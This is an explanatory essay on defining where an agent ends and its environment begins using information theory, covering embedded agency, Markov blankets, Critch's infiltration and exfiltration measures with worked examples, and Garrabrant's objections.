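# Where an agent ends: defining the boundary between agent and environment by information flow

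## Why is it hard to say where an agent ends?

An agent is something that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a worm, a chess program, or perhaps a company. Everything else is its environment. Most theories of rational choice, and most work in artificial intelligence, take the line between the two as given. An *embedded agent*, one that is itself part of the world it acts on, has no such line drawn in advance. It is made of the same stuff as its surroundings, and things constantly pass in and out of it.

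Some researchers try to draw the line with information theory, the mathematics of how much you can learn about one thing from another. They define a boundary as whatever makes the inside and outside of an agent nearly independent. When the two aren't fully independent, the number of bits that get past the boundary measures how soft it is.

### The standard picture

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward, then sends back an action. It tries to make its total reward large. Nothing else passes between the agent and the world. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, calls this a Cartesian setup and gives two examples of what it rules out. A psychedelic mushroom changes how the eater thinks, whereas an ordinary observation only provides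 something to think about. An agent might also drop an anvil on its own head. Neither can do any harm in a Cartesian universe, because the world can only send the agent observations.

The purest version of the picture in which agent and environment are separate is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent. AIXI considers every environment that some computer program q could produce and gives each a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits. It rules out the environments that are inconsistent with its observations and takes the action with the highest expected reward over the rest. Because all these environments are computable and AIXI is not, AIXI cannot be part of any environment it considers. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call agents of this kind "dualistic". Their example is Alexei, who plays a video game and interacts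 with it only through the controller and the screen. Alexei can model the whole game in his head without ever having to think about himself.

Demski and Garrabrant contrast him with Emmy, a robot who lives in the world she is trying to change. Emmy is smaller than her environment, she can reason about and modify herself, and her parts resemble the parts of everything else. She also lacks well-defined input and output channels, which matters most here. If the world contained a second robot with the same program and memories, the program would produce its output in two places. They say that whether the other robot's movement is also Emmy's action depends on how one draws the boundary around "yourself", so looking for her actions doesn't help locate that boundary.

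The output side of the boundary is hard to define even when the agent has no copies. Alexei's button presses are free inputs to a function, but Emmy's next move is a fact about the world she is modelling. Suppose she can work out that she will take a ten-dollar bill and leave a five-dollar one. Taking the five then has probability zero, so if she calculates what she would get by conditioning on taking it, the result is 0/0.

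Whether AIXI itself breaks down when it is part of the world is less settled than one might expect. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines the question because Wyeth could find no solid formal proof that it does, and the paper's results are partly positive and partly negative. The missing channels are a separate problem that a better theorem about AIXI would not solve.

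In an earlier paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) described an agent computed by its environment. One of their illustrations uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. The agent begins as a patch of cells with a definite edge, and it scores for as long as some pattern in the patch, its "heart", survives the debris that drifts in from outside. Orseau and Ring observe that once the patch and its surroundings interact, the boundary between them may quickly blur or disappear, and the heart may move off the original cells altogether. They say their framework makes it possible to discuss where the boundary lies, but they leave the question open. In *Embedded World-Models*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Demski and Garrabrant worked, also objected that Orseau's approach still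 judges the agent from the standpoint of a designer outside the world, a standpoint that an embedded agent does not have.

One reply is that the line can go wherever it is convenient. A common rule in reinforcement learning is that anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to its environment, including a robot's motors and sensors or a person's muscles. The textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* instead counts the body as part of the agent. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that moving the line changes the optimal value function, which gives the total reward obtainable from each situation and action if all later choices are the best ones. Many learning algorithms still behave identically wherever the line is drawn, provided the method of approximation stays fixed. But many of the mathematical guarantees for those algorithms rest on assumptions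 that can hold for one line and fail for another in the same problem.

So choosing the boundary for convenience works when running a program somebody wrote, because the programmer knows which part of the world is the program, but it doesn't work for things nobody designed.

### A cell, a notebook and a nest

A physical surface is the obvious candidate for an agent's boundary, but it can enclose things that hardly belong to the agent. A virus that infects a living cell, for example, is inside the cell's membrane but is hardly part of the cell. The virus's own boundary is also unclear, because the active parasite consists largely of components that the host's genes encode, as Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) point out in *The information theory of individuality*. Human skin encloses some 30 trillion human cells and, on the figures they cite, 37 trillion microbes. Krakauer and colleagues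 suspect that membranes are just one way that some systems hold together, and so a poor place to start a definition.

Some things outside a person's skin are arguably part of the agent. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto looks up the address in his notebook and goes. Clark and Chalmers hold that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up. They add a twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inward, but whose notebook says 51st Street because of an old writing mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, so a complete description of everything inside the skin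 can't predict where either man will go.

Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he is reliably coupled to it, meaning it is there whenever he needs it. Owning it is not enough, since he owns his shoes too. Critics reply that being coupled to a thing does not make it part of the person, an objection that Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, trace to the philosophers Adams and Aizawa. The objection has force, since a sailor is reliably coupled to the sea, which is not part of the sailor. Harutyunyan and colleagues still take Otto's case as a reason to doubt the strict separation of agent and environment in reinforcement learning, where a program might just as well learn to store what it needs in the world as in its own memory.

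Experiments on ant colonies make it harder to defend the common-sense view that each ant is an agent and the colony, which has no skin, is a crowd. Gal and Kronauer (2022), in *The emergence of a collective sensory response threshold in ant colonies*, kept clonal raider ants on a floor whose temperature they could raise. Colonies of 36 workers evacuated the nest, nearly all together, once the floor passed about 34 °C. When the researchers varied colony size from 10 ants to 200, they found that larger colonies had a higher threshold. If the ants were merely pooling their separate estimates of the heat, larger colonies should have been more accurate but had the same threshold, and if numbers helped them notice danger, the threshold should have fallen. Gal and Kronauer interpret the result as a decision that combines the outside temperature with the colony's size, which is part of its internal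 state. O'Shea-Wheller, Sendova-Franks and Franks (2015), in *Differentiated Anti-Predation Responses in a Superorganism*, studied another species and found that a colony evacuates when ants vanish from inside the nest but withdraws into it when scouts vanish at the periphery, much as an animal might react differently to a wound in the trunk and a wound in a limb.

Biologists had reasons to treat colonies as individuals long before these experiments. *Revising the Superorganism* lists several, including that colonies persist, develop, and do not merge with one another. None of this proves that a colony is an agent. A theatre audience also leaves together when the alarm rings, and that does not make the audience an agent. But if a colony is an agent, its boundary runs through the open air between ants that may be some distance apart, so we could not find it by inspecting surfaces.

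### Measuring dependence with coins

Twin Otto suggests a different test, based on which parts of the world one needs to know to predict which others. Making this test precise takes a few tools, all of which can be applied to coins.

The world is usually modelled as a *Markov chain*, a system that changes in steps and in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. A coin that someone turns over each minute with probability one quarter is a Markov chain, because the side facing up now helps predict the next one, and once that side is known, earlier ones add no information. In the study of boundaries, the state is that of the whole world, including the agent.

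*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable X with possible values x,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none.

*Mutual information* is the number of bits that one variable tells about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y),

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. A fair coin and a perfect photograph of it share 1 bit, and two separately tossed coins share 0. If the camera records the wrong side one time in ten, the photograph still carries about 0.53 bits about the coin.

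*Conditional mutual information*, I(X;Y|Z), is the number of bits of information X gives about Y once Z is known. It can be larger than the plain mutual information, I(X;Y). Suppose X and Y are the results of tossing two fair coins, and Z is whether they match. Seeing one coin gives no information about the other, so I(X;Y) is 0 bits. But if you already know whether they match, you can work out one coin from the other, so I(X;Y|Z) is 1 bit.

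When the conditional mutual information is zero, X and Y are *conditionally independent* given Z. For example, suppose we photocopy the unreliable photograph on an equally unreliable copier. The photocopy carries about 0.32 bits of information about the coin, but it adds nothing for someone who already has the photograph.

The last tool is the *Markov blanket*, Judea Pearl's 1988 name for any set of variables that, once known, makes a given variable independent of everything else. In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly influences, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. A variable's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects together form a blanket for it. Suppose somebody sets coin X by copying coin U, with occasional mistakes, and an unreliable bell tends to ring when X matches a third coin, W. Then U, W and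 the bell form a blanket for X. W must be included for the same reason that the card mattered above. W alone gives no information about X, but together with the bell it does.

The same idea applies to a group of variables. If the group is the inside of an agent, all dependence between inside and outside must pass through its blanket, which makes the blanket an appealing definition of the agent's edge. But Pearl's notion describes the edge of a thing that somebody has already chosen, because every variable in a diagram has a blanket, including the coin and the brain cell, and enlarging any blanket gives another. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his followers use blankets more ambitiously, to mark the physical boundary of an organism. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* treats that as a different concept under the same name.

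### Two demands on a definition

A definition of the boundary should pick out an edge without anyone first pointing to the agent, because a definition that takes the agent as an input leaves the hard part to the user. Krakauer and colleagues illustrate the problem with visitors to another planet, who would ideally have a procedure for finding the individuals there from measurements, with very little prior knowledge of what life on the planet is like. Even then, somebody has to decide what to measure. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) tries to avoid taking the agent as an input by treating the boundary as the solution to an optimisation problem. Outside influence must enter only through the boundary variables, and among the divisions that satisfy this, the best description of the agent is the one that scores highest on the paper's measures of intelligence and consciousness.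 This yields an edge without anyone pointing to the agent, but the edge then depends on two quantities about which there is even less agreement than about boundaries.

The boundary must also let some information through. If it were perfectly sealed, the mutual information between the inside and the outside would stay at zero. The agent could not perceive, because its memory would match the world no more often than chance. It could not act either, because the probabilities of what happens in the world would be the same whatever it decided to do.

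What one wants to keep small is the traffic that bypasses the proper channels. Imagine a woman in a closed room. Every minute somebody outside tosses a fair coin and slides the one-in-ten-wrong photograph of it through a slot. The slot is a channel, and it brings her 0.53 bits per toss. Now let the wall be so thin that she can hear which way the coin fell. She learns the full 1 bit, and the difference, 0.47 bits, is the leak. In symbols,

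I(coin; photograph, sound) = I(coin; photograph) + I(coin; sound | photograph),

and the second term on the right is what came through the wall. A Markov blanket in the strict sense requires that term to be exactly zero. Real membranes and skulls never manage this, so an exact definition would leave the physical world with few agents or none. Andrew Critch's definition, from his *«Boundaries» Sequence*, counts the leaked bits instead of forbidding them.

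The calculation works only because the example labelled the slot as the channel. If the wall had been declared a sense organ, the leak would have been zero. Yudkowsky's mushroom raises the same difficulty. It enters by the mouth, which is a normal route for food, so one could insist that the eater has simply perceived something unusual. The two demands therefore conflict, because anyone free to redraw the channels can make every leak vanish, and a definition that finds edges unaided needs some rule to prevent this. The size of a leak also doesn't show how much it matters, since whether the anvil fell is at most one bit of information.

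Even a definition that met both demands would not define an agent, because a rock also has a clear boundary. The essay *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* argues that rocks are in a sense too independent of their surroundings, whereas agents constantly sample the world and send information back into it. One could therefore require the exchange to lie between a lower limit, which excludes rocks, and an upper limit, which excludes pure noise. The essay treats this idea as inadequate, because people are also parts of families and companies, and a pair of limits does not describe agents nested inside agents well. A commenter disputes that rocks are so independent, since a hammer blow destroys a rock, whereas a person is injured but survives because living things work to keep themselves within certain bounds. That contrast seems right, but it supports the larger point that a boundary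 is at most a necessary condition for being an agent, because this upkeep is more than just having a boundary. How much has to be added depends on how broadly one uses the word "agent", which *Agents and Environments* applies even to a lamp.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) shows how far one can get without meeting either demand. It models the agent as a small automaton inside a world that can carry out any computation and in which every location follows the same local rule, as in the Game of Life. Any finite patch of such a world has a "boundary-space", the surrounding locations that one must know, besides the patch itself, to determine the patch's next state. For a single cell in Life these are its eight neighbours, and looking two steps ahead requires a wider ring. The automaton has an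 input region, an output region and an internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the input region is exactly the boundary-space of the internal state over some number of steps, the automaton is equivalent to the standard agent with a memory, acting on a world that it sees only in part. They also prove that the automaton's capacity cannot exceed the size of its internal state space, so there are behaviours it can never produce, however well it learns. This is a real gain, because the channels of reinforcement learning now follow from a condition on the physics and the agent's smallness needs no separate assumption. But the division into input, output and inside is part of the automaton's definition, and the input region must match the boundary-space exactly. If a single cell outside the input region can affect the internal state within those steps, the theorem no longer applies.

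## How can a boundary be measured by the information that leaks through it?

The woman behind the thin wall learned 0.47 bits per toss that did not come through the slot. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch turned this kind of subtraction into a definition, in his «Boundaries» Sequence. He wanted it to cover cell membranes, fences and national borders, so he writes about living systems, many of which are not very agent-like. A living system, on his definition, is

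- (a) a part of the world, with
- (b) a boundary that approximately separates its interior from everything else, where
- (c) some features of the boundary carry influence outward and others carry it inward, and
- (d) the boundary and the interior together make decisions that keep all four of these clauses true.

Clauses (a) to (c) lead to a measurement in bits. Clause (d) is stranger, because it refers to itself.

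### Four variables and sixteen arrows

Critch models the whole world as a Markov chain. The probabilities of the starting state and of each next state given the current one determine the *history distribution*, which assigns a probability to every possible history of the world. All the bit counts below come from this distribution, and choosing it is a separate problem when working with real data. Critch knowingly leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, but he doesn't think this makes the concept useless.

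He then splits the state into four variables. The *interior*, V, is what he calls the viscera. The *active part* of the boundary, A, consists of the features that the interior mainly controls, which can be read as the system's actions. The *passive part* of the boundary, P, consists of the features that the environment mainly controls, which can be read as the system's perceptions. The *environment*, E, is everything else. The four variables must cover the whole state without overlapping, but they need not correspond to regions of space.

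Over one time step, each of the four could influence each of the four at the next step, which makes sixteen possible arrows. Critch requires four of them to be nearly absent:

- from E to the next V
- from E to the next A
- from V to the next E
- from V to the next P.

The other twelve are unrestricted. For example, the environment may affect the passive part, which may affect the interior one step later. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language account of the definition, illustrates this route with light that activates the eyes, which then send information to the brain. It also gives everyday examples of leaks in both directions. Viruses in the air affect a person in ways the person cannot control, and a person's brain waves spread outward whether or not the person does anything. The virus is the less clear case because, like Yudkowsky's mushroom, it counts as a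 leak only if P excludes the route by which it entered.

### Infiltration and exfiltration

To measure how nearly absent the four arrows are, Critch uses conditional mutual information. With a prime marking the next time step, he defines

infiltration = Agg I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = Agg I((P′, E′); V | A, P, E).

*Infiltration* is the number of bits of information that the present environment adds about the next interior and the next actions, once the present interior, actions and perceptions are known. *Exfiltration* is the number of bits that the present interior adds about the next perceptions and the next environment, once the present actions, perceptions and environment are known. "Agg" combines the numbers from successive steps into one, for example by taking their average or maximum. If both quantities are zero, the boundary is perfect. If they are small but not zero,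 it is a *soft boundary*, which Critch calls an "approximate directed Markov blanket".

The formulas condition on the system's own state, which lets them count leaks they would otherwise miss. Suppose that V is a fair coin and the next V records whether the weather differs from the present V. The weather alone then gives no information about the next V, but it gives a full bit once the present V is known. An encrypted leak therefore counts in full if the key is inside the system.

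The four variables are also complete descriptions, so a cosmic ray that moves one atom in a brain adds to the infiltration in the same way as a drug that changes the person's mind. Critch accepts that nearly every real system will leak by this measure, and mentions compressed versions of the variables as possible future work.

### A sensor, a lamp and a stray wire

A small device shows how the formulas work. It has a sensor (P), a one-bit memory (V) and a switch (A). The environment consists of the weather and a lamp. At each step:

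- the weather is a fresh fair coin, sun or rain
- P′ = the weather
- V′ = P, except that with probability q a stray wire copies the weather straight into the memory
- A′ = V
- lamp′ = A.

With q = 0, the weather passes from the sensor to the memory, then to the switch, then to the lamp, one step at a time, so the lamp shows the weather of four steps ago.

A′ is a copy of V, so the environment tells someone who knows V nothing more about A′, and any leak must show up in V′. The lamp has no influence on V′. The infiltration is therefore the uncertainty about V′ given P, minus the uncertainty given both P and the weather.

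We write h(x) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. V′ differs from P only when the wire acts, which has probability q, and the weather differs from P, which has probability one half. So V′ differs from P with probability q/2, and someone who knows only P has uncertainty h(q/2) about V′.

For someone who also knows the weather, there are two cases. Half the time the weather agrees with P, and V′ is then certain. The other half of the time V′ depends on whether the wire acts, so the uncertainty is h(q). The average is h(q)/2, and therefore

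infiltration = h(q/2) − h(q)/2.

This is 0 bits at q = 0, 0.05 at q = 0.1, 0.31 at q = 0.5 and 1 at q = 1. For small q it is roughly q/2, because the wire makes a difference only when the weather has just changed. At q = 1 the memory always takes the weather from the wire, so the whole bit bypasses the sensor.

If the wire ran to the switch instead of the memory, the formula would give the same numbers. The device's actions would then sometimes follow the weather without involving its interior, which is why the definition of infiltration includes A′ as well as V′.

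The exfiltration is 0 for every q. The next sensor reading copies the weather, the next weather is a fresh coin flip, and the lamp's next state copies A, so the memory doesn't help predict any of them once A, P and E are known.

Suppose we remove the wire, so that q = 0, and add an onlooker outside the device. At each step the onlooker's record copies V half the time and is otherwise a coin flip. The record then matches V with probability 3/4, and the exfiltration is 1 − h(1/4) = 0.19 bits. If the onlooker watched the switch instead, the exfiltration would be 0 however accurate the record was. The lamp shows the same bit to everybody one step after the onlooker records it. So exfiltration measures only the information that gets out without going through A, not secrecy in general.

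The device with q = 1 shows why Critch compares successive steps instead of asking whether A and P form a Markov blanket at each moment. At every moment, its memory and its sensor both hold the last step's weather, so V adds no information about the environment once you know P. A and P are therefore a perfect blanket at every moment, even though the sensor has no effect on anything inside. This test also misses the onlooker, because by the time the record exists, the switch holds the same bit.

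### What the choice of average or maximum hides

Critch leaves the choice of "Agg" open and suggests an average, a discounted average or a maximum. These can give very different results. Suppose a clock connects the wire for one step in every thousand, and on that step the memory is certain to copy the weather. The average infiltration is 0.001 bits, which makes the device look almost sealed, but the maximum is 1 bit. Critch's histories are also infinite, so a finite number of breaches adds nothing to a plain average over the whole history.

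The maximum has the opposite fault. It is 1 bit both for a device that leaks fully once in its whole history and for one that leaks fully at every step.

The maximum over time can also miss breaches altogether. Consider a device without the clock, whose wire acts at random with q = 0.002, or about once in five hundred steps. Its average infiltration is again 0.001 bits, but its maximum is now 0.001 bits too, because the bit count at each step is already an average over everything that might happen at that step. The maximum therefore detects a breach only if the breach happens at a time fixed in advance. Rare accidents have no fixed time, so both the average and the maximum miss them.

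A discounted average keeps a single breach visible but gives it less weight the later it comes. If each step has 0.99 times the weight of the one before, a breach at step 500 has less than a hundredth of the weight of a breach at the start. That seems hard to justify for an organism, which has as much reason to stay intact on its five-hundredth day as on its first.

The length of a time step also matters. Critch doesn't consider it crucial and remarks that one could add a parameter for it later, but it is crucial in the example. If we observe the sealed device, with no wire and no onlooker, only at every second step, the infiltration and exfiltration both become 1 bit without any change to the device. The infiltration arises because the weather takes two steps to reach the memory through the sensor. V at the next observation therefore equals the weather at the present one, which nothing in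 the present V, A or P helps to predict. The exfiltration arises because the memory likewise takes two steps to reach the lamp.

The formulas count any influence that crosses the whole boundary in a single step as a leak, even if it went through the proper channel. A step must therefore be shorter than the time a signal needs to pass through that channel. But very short steps spread the same leak over more steps, which reduces the number of bits in each. Comparing a bacterium with a country would require choosing a suitable step for each and stating the leaks in bits per second.

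The definition also doesn't specify how small a leak has to be. *Unsupervised agent discovery*, a 2025 attempt to find agents in simulated data, sets a tolerance ε and accepts any boundary whose remaining mutual information falls below it. The paper argues that the only true physical blanket is the light cone (the region of space and time from which influences could have arrived at all), and that agents need leaks to learn. The first point supports having a tolerance, but the second doesn't hold in Critch's scheme, where learning goes through P. The sealed device receives a full bit about the weather at every step, even though its infiltration is 0.

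### Predicting a system without looking outside it

Infiltration has a second meaning, based on a *decision rule*, which describes the system's behavior using only information about the system. It assigns probabilities to V′ and A′ given V, A and P. The true probabilities may also depend on E, so a decision rule can be wrong. Critch calls the size of this error the *description error*.

He allows several measures of this error and requires only that it be zero exactly when the rule agrees perfectly with the true dynamics. It follows that a system with a perfect decision rule has no infiltration. One of the measures he suggests gives a much stronger result. This is the average *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. If the true probabilities are T and somebody forecasts with r instead, it is

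D(T‖r) = Σ T(x) log₂ (T(x)/r(x)),

which is the number of extra bits of surprise that the forecaster suffers on average.

Let T stand for the true probabilities of V′ and A′ given all four variables. Let r* stand for the probabilities given only V, A and P, which one obtains by averaging T over the environments that might be present. Then for any decision rule r,

average D(T‖r) = I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P) + average D(r*‖r).

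We can split log(T/r) into log(T/r*) + log(r*/r). The average of the first term is the conditional mutual information, by definition. The second term doesn't involve E, so its average is the KL divergence of r from r*, which is never negative and is zero only if the two sets of probabilities agree. The error is therefore smallest when r = r*, where it equals the infiltration for that step.

*C-MI-GAN* (2020), a paper on estimating conditional mutual information with neural networks, uses the same short argument, and Han, Jana and Wu (2021), in *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap*, list the result as well known. Neither work is about boundaries. But if a forecaster predicts the system's next interior and actions while ignoring the environment, then infiltration is how much worse its best possible predictions are, per step, than if it also used the environment.

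In the device with q = 0.5, the best decision rule assigns probability 3/4 to V′ being equal to P. When the weather agrees with P, V′ always equals P, and the rule has an error of log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits because it gave that outcome a probability of only 3/4. When the weather disagrees, V′ is a fair coin, and the error is 0.208 bits. The average error is 0.31 bits, which is the infiltration. A rule that always treats V′ as a fair coin has an average error of 0.50 bits, of which 0.31 is infiltration and 0.19 is due to poor forecasting. The rule that V′ always equals P has an infinite error, because it assigns probability zero to something that happens.

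This exact match holds only for the KL divergence. Critch's other suggestion is the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn the forecast into the true distribution. If the two values of the memory are one unit apart, the smallest possible average error is q/2. This is 0.25 at q = 0.5, where the infiltration is 0.31 bits, and 0.5 at q = 1, where the infiltration is 1 bit. Under this distance, the rule that V′ always equals P does as well as any other. Both measures identify the same boundaries as perfect, which is all that Critch required, but they give different values for how bad an imperfect boundary is.

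Critch stresses that a small description error doesn't mean that the system decides well. The rule "double the stake after every loss" can describe a gambler's behavior very accurately, even though it is a poor way to bet.

An observer who has to learn a prediction rule by watching will predict less accurately than the best rule would. Han and colleagues study a forecaster who tries to predict the next state of a Markov chain without knowing its transition probabilities. With k states and n observations, where k is at least 3 and not too large compared with √n, the best method has a worst-case error of the order of (k²/n) log(n/k²). If the forecaster starts with a prior distribution over possible chains, the smallest expected error is again a conditional mutual information, with the unknown transition probabilities playing the role of the environment. So an observer of a real organism has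 two sources of error, not looking outside the organism and not having watched it for long enough. The second error grows with the number of states, which is enormous even inside a small organism.

The counterpart for exfiltration is a *situation rule*, which gives probabilities for P′ and E′ based on A, P and E but not V. By the same argument, the smallest average KL divergence of any situation rule from the true dynamics equals the exfiltration. In the world with the onlooker, the best situation rule gives each value of the next record a probability of 1/2 and loses 0.19 bits per step. Critch suggests that we may say a system has a niche when a situation rule keeps working over time because the environment is hospitable enough.

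### The clause that refers to itself

Clause (d) requires the system's decisions to perpetuate all four clauses, including (d). Critch calls this somewhat circular and compares it to a fixed point, a solution that a procedure returns unchanged. He includes the clause because systems that act to preserve themselves last longer and so become more common.

Taken literally, clause (d) doesn't determine which systems are alive. It is consistent to suppose that nothing is alive, because then no system's decisions keep it alive and clause (d) is false of everything. It is also consistent to suppose that the living systems are all those whose decisions keep clauses (a) to (c) true indefinitely. A standard remedy in mathematics is to take the largest class of things that satisfies the definition. Critch doesn't use this remedy, but it would work here, because admitting more systems to the class never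 makes another system fail the clause.

His formal version avoids the circle in a different way. He chooses a decision rule r from some family, such as all the rules that a certain neural network can represent, and combines the rule's description errors over a stretch of time. If the combined error is small, the rule fits that stretch well. This definition doesn't refer to itself, because r is a fixed function and the combined error is a number. A good fit implies that the infiltration stayed small, because the error at each step (in KL terms) is at least as large as the infiltration. It also implies that the system did nothing that made the rule stop describing it. For example, if a bacterium swims into acid and dissolves, the rule that predicted its swimming soon becomes useless.

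The formal version is well defined once we choose the rule, the time period, the way of combining errors and the distribution over histories. The period must be finite, or at least well chosen, because every organism fails over a long enough period.

However, the formal definition is weaker than the verbal one. To perpetuate something is to be part of the reason it continues. The sealed device has a perfect decision rule for ever, namely V′ = P and A′ = V, but its decisions do nothing to keep it sealed. It would be just as sealed if the lamp were always off. The formula measures only whether the boundary lasts. Accounting for why it lasts would require comparing what happened with what would have happened if the system had decided otherwise. This comparison has the same problem as Emmy's with the five-dollar bill, because the history distribution may give the other decision a probability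 of zero.

In another respect the formal version is stricter than a limit on infiltration, because the same rule has to fit throughout. If the climate becomes permanently sunny for the device with q = 0.5, the infiltration falls to 0, since weather that never varies carries no information. But the old rule still assigns a probability of 1/4 to the memory differing from the sensor, so it now loses 0.415 bits at every step. By that rule, the device has become harder to describe even though its boundary is now perfect. This happens because the true rule depends on what the wire carries, which no decision rule can mention. The best decision rule for a leaky system therefore always depends partly on its surroundings.

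### Do actions and perceptions divide the boundary?

Scott Garrabrant agreed with most of Critch's definition and thought its use of direction improved on his own habit of treating inside and outside symmetrically. But he objected to dividing the boundary into an active part, A, and a passive part, P. He proposed defining the active part as the smallest part of the boundary that contains all the information flowing from the interior, and the passive part as the smallest part that contains all the information flowing from the environment. Together these parts cover the boundary, but they may overlap. Alternatively, the parts could be defined by where the agent thinks its interventions and perceptions are, in which case some of the boundary might belong to neither.

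Critch replied that he only needs the interior to be *mainly* in control of A and the environment to be mainly in control of P. He suggested dividing the boundary into many fine features and using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together, to decide where each feature goes. The rule gives each player the average of what they add on joining, taken over every order in which the players could join. A feature would go to A if the interior's share is larger and to P if the environment's share is larger, so each feature would belong to exactly one part. Garrabrant conceded that this yields a division by definition, but he doubted that the resulting categories are natural and expected both sides or neither to control some features.

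The proposal is easy to test on the device. Critch didn't say what the payoff should be, but mutual information is the obvious choice given the rest of his definition. The interior's share in a boundary feature B is then

½ I(V; B′) + ½ I(V; B′ | E),

and the environment's share is the same with V and E exchanged. In the sealed device, the environment gets the whole bit for the sensor and the interior gets the whole bit for the switch, which is the right answer.

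Now add a shutter that opens when the memory and the weather differ. The shutter's state can't be predicted from the memory or the weather alone, but the two together determine it. The Shapley value gives each side half a bit, and breaking the tie arbitrarily does not help. If the shutter goes into A, the weather directly affects an action, and the infiltration is 1 bit. If it goes into P, the interior directly affects a perception, and the exfiltration is 1 bit. The device had no leaks before, but now it leaks either way because it has a part that both sides control. Such parts are common in living things. The width of a person's pupils, for example, depends on both the light and how excited the person is.

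A more refined way of dividing credit for information gives Garrabrant some support. *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory* (Ay, Polani and Virgo, 2019) divides the information that several sources carry about a target among all combinations of the sources. Each combination gets credit only for what its smaller parts don't already provide. The shares are never negative, they add up to the total, and they follow from a generalisation of the Shapley value. On this method, neither the memory nor the weather gets any credit for the shutter, and the pair gets the whole bit. This puts the bit in a category of features belonging to both sides, which Critch's rule was meant to do without. Ay and colleagues also point out that other weightings would satisfy the same list of desirable properties, so game theory alone doesn't single out one division.

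A worse problem arises when the inside and the outside resemble each other. Suppose the memory always holds the same value as a thermometer on the wall outside, and the switch takes its setting from the memory alone. The memory and the thermometer each predict the switch perfectly, and neither adds anything to the other. Both versions of the Shapley value therefore divide the credit equally, although the thermometer has no control over the switch. An agent that perceives its surroundings well will often be in this position. Critch's wording is about control, and to find out whether one thing controls another, one generally has to change the first and see whether the second changes. Ay and Polani's earlier measure of causal information flow relies on interventions of this kind, and something like it would suit Critch's purpose better than shares of mutual information.

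Even where a clean division exists, it can be hard to detect. The program in *unsupervised agent discovery* sorts the variables of simple simulated agents into sensory, active and internal, but it tends to misclassify variables that rarely change.

In *Boundaries vs Frames*, Garrabrant sets out a fuller alternative that treats the boundary as the overlap of the inside and the outside. For example, some atoms are part of the United States, some are part of Canada, and some lie on the border and could count as both. Given the state of the overlap, the inside and the outside are independent. Garrabrant also prefers to divide the possible states of the world rather than its objects, since a gene, a meme or an algorithm is not a particular set of atoms. Critch did not object, because he wants his own definition to apply to social boundaries. They agreed to call pieces of physical space "parts"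 and pieces of the state "factors".

In this picture the shutter is part of the overlap. But the picture doesn't show which way information flows, and Garrabrant acknowledges in *Boundaries vs Frames* that his mathematical framework cannot yet express direction. He still wants to distinguish two directions, because he describes maintaining a boundary as maintaining both free will, by stopping the outside from controlling the inside, and privacy, by keeping information in. These correspond closely to low infiltration and low exfiltration.

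One way to combine the two views would be to keep Critch's formulas but allow a third class of boundary features, under joint control, that neither formula penalises. The shutter would then add nothing to either measure. It is hard to decide how large this class may be. If it includes the whole boundary, only two forbidden arrows remain, from E to the next V and from V to the next E. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* uses this simplified version, leaving out the division into A and P as unnecessary for its purpose. In that version, a wire from the weather to the switch is not a leak, because it only touches the boundary. Nor would it be a leak if somebody took hold of another person's hand and signed a letter with it. Critch's version counts the forced signature as infiltration, provided that the hand belongs to A.

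## Can the line be drawn by asking what predicts a system's future?

Critch's definition requires marking out an interior and two kinds of boundary before anyone can count bits, and a part like the shutter fits neither kind of boundary. An older approach only requires dividing the world into a system, S, and everything else, E. If S alone predicts its next state almost as well as S and E do together, that counts in favour of drawing the line between them.

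### Sharing out the credit

Together, S and E carry I(S′; S, E) bits about the system's next state. The chain rule splits this number in two ways:

I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; S) + I(S′; E | S)

I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; E) + I(S′; S | E).

The first line counts everything the system could have predicted alone toward the system, and only what the environment adds toward the environment. The second line does the reverse. The totals are equal, but the lines divide some of the information differently. For example, a bear's fat reserves and the date both predict that the bear will soon hibernate. This shared information counts toward the bear in the first line and toward its environment in the second. Information that only the two sides together can supply counts toward the environment in the first line and toward the system in the second.

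The term I(S′; E | S) measures the new information flowing into the system. When it is zero, the system has *informational closure*, which means that if you know the system's current state, knowing its environment doesn't help you predict its next one. This is weaker than isolation because, as Krakauer and colleagues note in the 2014 version of their paper on individuality, a closed system may still depend causally on its environment, as long as the system's own state already predicts every influence. For example, the night air cools a lizard, but if the lizard's internal clock is synchronized with the sun, its state may already predict the cooling.

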